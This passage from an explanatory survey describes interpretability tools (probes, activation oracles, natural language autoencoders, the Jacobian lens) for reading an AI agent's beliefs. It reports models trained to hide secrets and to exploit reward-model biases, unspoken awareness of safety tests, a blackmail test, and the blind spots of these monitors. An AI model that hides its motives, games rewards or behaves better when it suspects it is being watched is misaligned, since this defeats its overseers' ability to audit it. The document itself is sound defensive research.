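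The vault also shows a weakness in the approximate guarantee. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two pieces of camera footage, and suppose a perfect fake replaces the diamond in one case out of 1,000. If the footage settles everything except whether the diamond is fake, the remaining uncertainty averages only 0.011 bits. That is less than in the coin example, but all of the error occurs when the diamond has been swapped. A translation could stay within the bound and still report a genuine diamond every time there was a fake, as the human simulator does. Preventing this would require an observation that distinguishes the two stones, such as a laboratory test.

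### Distinctions with no human concept

Wentworth and Lorell take the apparent similarity between models, discussed in the previous section, as a sign that different minds usually arrive at the same concepts. In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues argued that language models may also use what they call *xeno-representations*, distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Two models could share such a distinction, so similarity between models would not show that people can understand the models' concepts.

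A model might use a concept that people have no word for. The researchers imagine a single internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, and a late step that changes a computer program's result. "An overturned expectation" loosely describes all three, but the model might be tracking something more precise. An unusual combination of familiar ideas does not count as such a concept, since people can understand a mermaid as part human and part fish.

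Pierucci and colleagues support this idea with an argument about *cardinality*, the size of sets. They define a property as any set of a network's possible internal states. If there are infinitely many states, the set of properties is larger than the set of all finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description in any language.

Real networks have a finite number of states, so every property of those states can be described, but most properties need very long descriptions. A toy network with ten activations that can each take 16 values has 16¹⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. Specifying a property means saying whether it includes each state, which takes 1.1 trillion yes-or-no choices. A list of those choices would fill about 137 gigabytes, and almost all properties have no description much shorter than that.

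This counting argument concerns *possible* properties, and almost all of them are arbitrary collections of states that no network would use. A 40-bit memory chip has as many states and properties as the toy network, but it has no concepts. A trained network's program and weights are a finite description of any distinction it computes. That description might mean nothing to a person, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect this. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that what trained models contain is an empirical question.

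Xeno-representations, which don't match any human concept, could have escaped notice because of how researchers search for them. To train a probe (a small classifier that looks for a property in a model's activations), a researcher needs examples labelled with a human concept, so the search finds only human concepts. The lack of known xeno-representations is therefore weak evidence against them, but this limitation of probes isn't evidence that they exist.

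To establish that a model has a concept that can't be put in human terms, the researchers want to find the same internal structure across many inputs and show that altering it changes the model's behaviour. Attempts to describe what the structure means should also give poor or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself stays stable. They propose these tests but report no confirmed example. A failed description would be hard to interpret, because a better one might come later. For example, people had no concept of a virus until the 1890s, and teachers now explain it to children.

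### How cooperation could preserve such distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues argue that training agents to cooperate could make these representations more likely. Suppose the finder and the washer train together for thousands of runs and earn more reward for shorter messages. They benefit from dropping any distinction that doesn't affect their shared task. Each robot's internal states also adapt to the messages, so that a short signal from one produces a useful state in the other. The code and the distinctions behind it gradually stabilise together. The reward depends on how well the robots coordinate, and nothing in it favours the categories people use.

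Some evidence supports each part of this process. Pierucci and colleagues cite Lee, Cho and Kiela, who found that agents trained in human language drifted away from it when rewarded only for success in a task, unless the training included other constraints. They also cite Ohmer and colleagues, who found that networks developed stronger representations of the attributes their shared code picked out, and that the partners' internal spaces became more alike.

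None of this shows that the shared distinctions lie beyond human concepts, because an unreadable code can have ordinary content, such as the rotations and colour changes in Capone's grid experiment. Conversely, according to Pierucci and colleagues, a grammatical English message could affect its receiver in ways a human reader would not expect.

### What people could inspect

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different situations. Suppose the robots share a natural latent, and a person predicts the same observations equally well and can explain how those observations are connected. The person then takes Bob's place in the theorem, so the robots' concept is a function of the person's own. The concept could still be foreign to people if that function were too complicated to grasp. Otherwise, foreign concepts can be natural latents only where agents predict better than people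 do, or where people can't explain what they predict. The unknown transistor effect in the vault is such a case.

A common ontology that people can inspect is therefore a reasonable aim for everyday household matters. Designers could choose its terms by testing for redundancy. If a plate has a stain on one side, two robots looking at it from opposite sides may disagree about whether it is "clean". "No stain visible on the front" is a safer term if both robots can see the front.

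Even if a robot's concepts can be put in human terms, its reports may not reflect what it knows. If both robots had reporters that simulated the same person, the reporters would give the same wrong answer whenever that person would be fooled, so their owner should not treat agreement as independent confirmation. A useful test needs facts that the tester knows but a person watching the scene would get wrong.

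The ontology could also include entries that nobody has translated. Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers locate an internal structure and measure its effects before they try to interpret it. An engineer with white-box access might find that a pattern appears just before the washer refuses to pick up a cup, and that suppressing the pattern makes the washer pick up the cup. The owner could then get an alert whenever the pattern appeared, even if nobody knew what it meant.

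## How one model reads beliefs from another's activations

The finder has just shut the cup in the study drawer and has not yet reported it. An auditor with white-box access can copy the finder's activations at that moment, but then needs a way to turn thousands of numbers into a statement about the cup. Researchers have built several tools for this, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to decide in advance. The outputs in this table are made up.

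| Instrument | What the auditor chooses, besides the activations to read | What it might return for the finder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One property and its possible values | "Cup in drawer: 0.88" |
| Activation oracle | A question in plain language | "In the desk drawer" |
| Natural language autoencoder | Nothing | A few short paragraphs, which may or may not mention the cup |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing | A ranked list of words, such as "drawer", "cup", "dirty" |

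### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a constant. If *h* is (2, 0.5, 1), *w* is (1.5, −1, 0.5) and *b* is −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and *p* is 0.88.

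To train the probe, the auditor needs activations labeled with the right answer. It could get them by running the finder through several hundred simulated scenes and recording whether the cup was in the drawer in each. Training then adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the drawer scenes and close to 0 for the others. A simpler method takes the average activation for the drawer scenes, subtracts the average for the other scenes, and uses the difference as *w*.

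Researchers at Anthropic used averages this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to build probes for concepts that a prompt implies but doesn't name. For "China", they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all their concepts. The variety keeps the probe from picking up the wording of any one prompt. The finder's auditor needs similar variety, because if the words "cup" and "drawer" appear together only in the drawer scenes, the probe can succeed by detecting those words. Some of the other scenes should therefore say that a child took the cup out of the drawer.

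A trained probe needs only 4,096 multiplications for an activation of 4,096 numbers, so an auditor can run it on every token the finder processes. But it tests for only one thing, so a probe for the kettle would need its own labelled scenes. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, as in the fruit-grid experiment described earlier.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that were themselves small neural networks did this well, but linear probes did poorly. The following year, Neel Nanda and colleagues got good results from linear probes by labelling each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour.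 The first linear probes had failed because their labels used different categories from the model's. A black piece belongs to the player about to move on one turn and usually to the opponent on the next, so a probe for "black" has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. An auditor who labels scenes by room could similarly miss a finder's belief about the cup's location if the finder records it as a distance.

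Probes can also recover degrees of belief. Suppose the cup must be in the drawer, on the shelf or in the sink. An ideal observer's belief is then three probabilities that add up to 1. We can draw this belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one location. With no evidence, the point is in the centre, at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Once the observer finds the shelf empty, the point moves to the middle of the side between the drawer and sink corners, at (1/2, 0, 1/2).

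In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences of symbols generated by artificial processes with hidden states. For each sequence, they calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state. One process had three states, so each belief could be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points formed a fractal. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced this fractal, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol. The result depended on knowing the correct beliefs exactly, which is possible for a small artificial process but not for a robot in a house.

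### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets the auditor ask a new question without training a new probe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by giving a copy of the subject model further training. To ask about the finder, an auditor would:

1. Copy the finder's activations from one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Where is the cup?"
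3. Run the oracle on the prompt and, after its second layer, add each copied activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish and write its answer.

The copied activations may be much larger or smaller than the oracle's own, so the software rescales them:

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + ‖*h*ᵢ‖ · *v*ᵢ / ‖*v*ᵢ‖

Here *h*ᵢ is the oracle's activation at placeholder *i*, *v*ᵢ is the copied activation, and ‖ ‖ stands for length. If *h*ᵢ is (6, 8), its length is 10. A copied activation of (0, 50) shrinks to (0, 10), and adding *h*ᵢ gives (6, 18). A copied activation of (0, 500) would give the same result. One oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, but it can't use information stored in their length.

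The oracles trained on three kinds of data:

- Conversations in which the model has an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The oracle answers questions about the instruction, in some cases from activations that cover only the conversation.
- Seven existing sets of labelled texts, turned into yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- Ordinary passages, from which the oracle receives activations for up to 20 tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. Nobody has to label these, so the supply is almost unlimited.

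The full training set had about 1 million examples. Training a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, and training one with 70 billion took 90 hours on the newer H200. Adding the third kind of data improved results on most measures, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. Another model receives an encoded instruction along with an ordinary request and follows the instruction without revealing it. The oracles had been trained on activations only from the original models, before researchers trained those models to keep secrets.

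| What the model hides | Oracle | Best earlier white-box method |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | 21% | 4% |
| An encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |

The oracle also beat the earlier white-box methods on a third task, in which models adapt to the user's gender but deny knowing it. It used a single question, while some of the earlier methods needed up to four steps tuned to each task. It was still wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five. On one of the three tasks, it did worse than the best black-box method, which has the model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

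An oracle might only be reconstructing the text the model has read. To test this, the researchers trained models on made-up biographies of 100 people, with six facts about each, such as a favourite food. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for the facts. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The text the models read contained none of these facts, so the oracles were getting at least some information that the models had learned in training. But when asked directly, the open models answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The gap may arise because a model does not retrieve someone's favourite food until it is asked about it.

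Reading the finder's belief should be easier, because the finder has just seen the cup and its context includes that observation. The wording of the question still matters. "Where is the cup?" is less leading than "Is the cup in the drawer?", which offers the oracle a plausible answer to agree with. The oracle isn't trained to express doubt and often answers when it has little evidence, so the auditor needs the checks described in the next section.

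### Natural language autoencoders

Even an oracle can't help an auditor who doesn't know what to ask. The finder may have left the cup in the drawer because it noticed a crack, and nobody would think to ask about cracks. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models and for open models. Each NLA has two parts, which start as copies of the subject model:

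- The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, with a small trained conversion at the end.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. Instead, the two parts train to minimise the reconstruction error

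*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is an activation, *z* is the verbalizer's explanation of it and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. A low error means that the explanation contained much of what sets this activation apart from others.

Untrained copies can't do this, because a language model's training never includes middle-layer activations as input in place of tokens. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, a round of preliminary training. They cut passages of text at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list what a language model would probably be attending to at each cut. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. The researchers acknowledge that this training biases the explanations in ways they have not studied carefully.

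Each step of the main training then works like this:

1. The software takes a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes explanations of them.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation.
3. To update the reconstructor, the training algorithm changes its weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error.
4. To update the verbalizer, the algorithm uses reinforcement learning. Each explanation earns the reward −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², and explanations with higher rewards become more likely.

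Both updates use the same batch, but the reconstructor's error signal does not pass back through the words to the verbalizer, which learns only from its reward.

### What the reconstruction score means

The researchers report progress as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

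Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. It is (1, 0) when the cup is in the drawer and (0, 1) when the cup is in the sink, and the two cases occur equally often. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

| Explanation | Reconstruction for drawer | Reconstruction for sink | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
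| "There is a cup" in both cases | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gives a hint of the place | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36 |
| Gives a clearer hint | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.18 | 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64 |

The real NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. But a real activation has thousands of numbers, and the cup's location may account for very little of the variation in them. If it accounts for 1%, leaving the cup out of the explanation lowers the score by at most 0.01. An auditor therefore can't tell from the score whether the NLA's explanation would include a particular belief.

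Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the explanations in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. The explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a text-classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

### Why the explanations stay in English

The verbalizer and the reconstructor play a signalling game like those described earlier, with the verbalizer as sender and the reconstructor as receiver. They could earn the same reward by using a private code instead of readable explanations. In early experiments without the warm start, some pairs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The warm start prevents this at first, and a further penalty during training helps keep the explanations readable.

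The researchers tested for a hidden code by rewording explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor used was in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than the exact choice or order of the words. The writing got steadily worse during training because the reward does not depend on style.

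### What an open description can find, and its cost

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. It once replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. An oracle could have answered a question about the user's native language, but nobody had a reason to ask that question.

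This openness takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Reading is also slow, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. It would have to write about 5 million tokens to read every token of a 10,000-token log of the finder's day, so an auditor would more likely read a few dozen activations from around the time the finder shut the drawer.

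An NLA also reads only the layer it was trained on. In a test on a model with a hidden motive, an NLA for a layer just before the middle mentioned the motive, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The finder may have a belief about the cup that the explanations of its activations don't mention. Any claim about the cup in those explanations may also be false, because NLAs sometimes invent details.

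### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

The best-known use of NLAs is to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can count how often the model says it suspects a test, but it might suspect one without saying so. They could ask it afterwards, but it might answer dishonestly, or the question might make it notice clues it had missed during the test.

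Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. Another model graded each explanation for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 explanations showed such signs. The grader agreed with the researchers' judgements on 97% of 186 explanations.

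These are some of the rates, most of them from the company's summary, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026):

| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share | Under 1% |

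In the destructive-coding transcripts, the model never said it suspected a test. The NLA rate was above 5% in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Both flagged internal transcripts were conversations about designing tests.

The rates also changed as expected when the researchers altered the model's activations or the prompts. They computed a direction in the activations that separates a prompt saying "this is a test" from a similar prompt that does not. Adding this direction raised the NLA rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

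The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the NLA and grader together raised a false alarm on one explanation in a thousand, they would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts in which the model did not suspect a test. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least for everyday subjects. The percentages also do not measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test.

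The method can also miss real suspicion. If a model suspects a test during only 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, 50 random tokens have about a 40% chance of including one of them. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly mentioned a test. Sampling only partly explains this, because the NLA detected no suspicion even at tokens right next to the model's statements about being tested.

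Some of the explanations are also unclear about what the model believes. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model could recognise the format of a well-known set of problems without concluding that someone is testing it now. The rate for SWE-bench may therefore include cases where the model lacked the suspicion that matters in a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

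### The part of a model's activity that it can talk about

Probes, oracles and NLAs all look for whatever an activation contains. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, looks for the part that could influence what the model says, either now or later. The Anthropic researchers who introduced it in July 2026 begin with this average for each layer ℓ:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*final,*t*′ / ∂*h*ₗ,*t*

The expression after "average of" describes how much a small change to each number in layer ℓ's activation at token *t* would change each number in the last layer's activation at token *t*′. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions *t* and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The effect in a single prompt depends on what that prompt asks for, so averaging over many prompts leaves the model's general tendency to put the information into words.

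To read an activation *h*, the software computes

softmax(*W*out · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

*W*out is the matrix the model already uses to score each token, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. The J-lens acts as a probe for every token in the vocabulary and needs no labelled examples. *J*ₗ only has to be computed once, and each reading then takes little more than one matrix multiplication per layer.

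Each token has its own direction in activation space, and usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the set of activations that can be built from a few such directions the *J-space*, and describes its contents as representations positioned to influence what the model might say. These representations account for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

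The J-space part of a model's representation is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a J-space part, which made up about 6% to 7% of its variation, and the rest. When they swapped one item's J-space part for another's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest instead, scaled to the same size, had the same result in 5% of trials.

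The J-space also contains steps that a model uses without writing them down. When Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-lens, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. In the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared while the model was still reading, similar to the unspoken awareness that the NLA found in Opus 4.6. These results come from Anthropic, which built the models, but it reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, has independently reproduced some of them on an open model.

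### What may lie outside J-space

A model can use information without relying on J-space, and sometimes the information doesn't appear there at all. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which required keeping track of their length. Numbers appeared in the J-lens when the researchers asked how long a line was, but not when the model was only breaking the lines in the right places.

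The model used information about line length to decide where to break the lines, so that information counts as a belief, but the J-lens did not show it. Similarly, if long training has made the finder avoid cracked cups routinely, it may avoid this one without "crack" appearing in a J-lens reading. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that well-practised misbehaviour could also go undetected by the lens.

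The lens also misses some of what a model could report. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to name may appear in pieces or not at all. Its readings for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens fails there. The lens also doesn't show how the words it returns relate to each other. If the cup is in the top drawer and a key is in the bottom one, the lens might return "cup", "key", "top" and "bottom", but it could return the same four words if the cup and key were swapped.

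J-space holds only a little at a time, so the auditor also has to choose the right moment to read it. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far showed up in the J-lens at any point. A finder that has searched a whole house will have most of what it saw in its KV cache, with very little of it in J-space. To see where the finder thinks the cup is, the auditor could run a copy of it on a question that depends on the cup's location, such as which room the washer should go to first, and read the J-lens before the copy answers. If "study" and "drawer" appear, the auditor can then use an oracle or a probe to find out which drawer.

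## How to tell whether a reading of an agent's beliefs is true

Suppose an activation oracle reads the finder's activations and answers "in the desk drawer". If the auditor opens the drawer and finds the cup, that shows only where the cup is. The finder might still believe the cup is on a shelf, and the oracle's answer might be a guess. Nobody can look up what the finder believes, so researchers have to test readings indirectly.

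### What would count as a belief

In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is a belief. For a probe that reads where the cup is, they amount to this:

- *Accuracy:* the readings are mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence:* the readings fit together. If "the cup is in the drawer" gets 0.88, "the cup is not in the drawer" should get about 0.12.
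- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading works for other subjects, such as kettles or train times.
- *Use:* the model relies on the information when it speaks or acts.

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still fail the last standard, because a network can hold information it never uses. Suppose an activation in the finder always correctly records whether the cup is in the drawer, but later layers compute the finder's route from the owner's request alone. If an engineer altered that activation, the finder would still take the same route.

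### Planting the answer

Researchers can test a method of reading beliefs against a known answer by training a secret into a model and checking whether the method finds it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles this way in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They used a test from Karvonen and colleagues in which each of 20 subject models hints at a secret word but never writes it. From the subject model, the oracle received only the activations for the last ten tokens of a request such as "Hint me". The rest of its input was the same for every word, so without the activations it could have been right at most 5% of the time. Answering freely, the oracles named the right word in 22% to 43% of 6,000 trials each.

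In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) reached 93% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 41% for Torrielli and colleagues' oracle on the same model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained their own subject models and gave the oracle activations from the subject's whole response, which in this case was a hint about the word. An oracle could partly reconstruct the hint and guess the word from it, as a person would. But the oracle's recovery of the word also stayed strong when the subject had to write text that revealed little about it.

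Researchers can also plant a motive as the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent had to find out why the model behaved this way. With a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data. The NLA helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to their common cause, but did not help it find significantly more of them.

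Both parts of that NLA began as copies of the model under investigation, so they had the invented documents in their own weights. An explanation that mentioned reward models could therefore have drawn on the verbalizer's memory as well as on the activation. This matters more for an auditor who wants to know what the model was thinking about at one moment than for one who only wants to know what training put into the model.

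Planted secrets may also be easier to read than ordinary beliefs. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes that identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the subject was answering an unrelated request. They point out that the training and test data included activations from the same trained copies, so the probes could have been identifying the copy rather than the word. If keeping a secret affects everything a model computes, a reader that finds secrets may still miss an ordinary belief, such as one about a cup that the finder noticed an hour ago.

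### Changing the reading and watching what happens

To test whether a model uses what a reader reports, an experimenter can change the reported content inside the model. NLAs make this fairly easy, because the reconstructor turns edited text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's explanation at the line break suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They then:

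1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation;
2. ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ;
3. added Δ to the model's activation at the line break, after rescaling it:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. If *h* has length 10 and α is 0.5, the added piece has length 5.

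The edit worked about half the time, making the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A failed edit doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong, because the plan might be spread over several tokens or have more effect at another layer. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction changed nothing in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, but there the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

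A successful edit can also have more than one explanation. Adding a direction related to "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

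Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this edit shows a causal connection but question whether it shows a belief. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers bring a penalty. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit would affect all three.

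They raise a similar objection to the NLA measurements of test awareness. The readings fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. That would happen if the model suspected tests less, but also if the underlying state tracked how artificial a prompt looks. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need artificial-looking requests that the model takes to be real and realistic ones that it takes to be tests. But choosing them requires already knowing what the model believes.

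### Whether the reader needs the activations

An oracle could also answer by reconstructing the text and adding its own knowledge, a possibility that Karvonen and colleagues tested with made-up biographies. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using earlier studies' questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They call information *privileged* if an auditor can get it from a model's internals but not from black-box access. They compared two ways of reading activations with a baseline in which a copy of the same model received no activations and read the original text and the question instead.

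| What answers the question | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, a method that needs no training | One activation | 38% | 27% |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning, a forerunner of activation oracles | Activations for the whole input | 64% | 61% |
| The baseline | Only the text | 64% | 68% |

On average, neither method beat the baseline, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a reader has learned anything from the subject's internals. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and had a second model answer from the reconstruction. The second model was right 82% of the time on currencies, compared with 79% for Latent Interpretation Tuning, and 76% of the time on athletes' sports, compared with 84%. A reader can therefore answer many of the questions by recovering the input text from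 the activations, without learning what the subject knows.

In the next test, readers and subjects knew different things. When the reader knew a fact that the subject didn't, it often reported its own knowledge as the subject's. An oracle could make the same mistake with the finder. It might detect that the finder is thinking about a cup and answer "in the kitchen", because cups are usually in kitchens.

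Despite these results, readers can find privileged information, as the secret-word tests show, since the word appears nowhere in the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for such information in ordinary documents by having Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, the model guessed better from NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations than from the document itself. Its activations apparently contained clues that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the activations.

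The text can't settle some questions, such as why a model made a mistake. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. An NLA explanation had to reveal whether the mark had caused the error. Scores rose early in the NLA's training, but neither further training nor richer input improved them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested predictions of whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictions from several activation readers, including NLAs, were no better than those from the transcript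 alone.

### Picking out an activation without describing it

The NLA's own score measures how well the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from its explanation. It does not test whether the explanation is true, because an explanation can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. If an explanation reads "a cup in a desk drawer, which the robot plans to hide from its partner", the words about the cup and the drawer might be enough to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that the claim about the robot's plan could then be false without lowering the score, and could even raise it by moving the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

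Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap in one publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He took the NLA's explanation of an activation from near the end of a conversation and had another model write rivals to it. Each rival changed one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and kept at least 96% of the wording. The reconstructor *R* then scored each account *c* by how closely its reconstruction pointed in the same direction as the real activation *h*:

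score = cos(*R*(*c*), *h*)

| Task | Success | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Score the explanation above explanations of other conversations | 320 of 320 | 50% |
| Pick the explained activation out of 40 | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Do the same after changing one claim | 94.9% | 2.5% |
| Score the explanation above a rival with one false claim | 60.2% | 50% |

The last result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance. The task is hard because a single false claim barely changes the reconstruction. It increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while an explanation of another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees. Lightly rewording the explanation without changing its meaning added 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised a faithful paraphrase far more than a false statement in nearly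 the same words.

Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanations were true, although NLAs often get details wrong. If the original claim was false too, the comparison had no right answer. False originals probably don't explain the whole result. Even if 30% of the original claims were false and the score performed at chance on those, it would have been right only about 65% of the time on the rest. The experiment also tests only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model intends, which matter most to an auditor.

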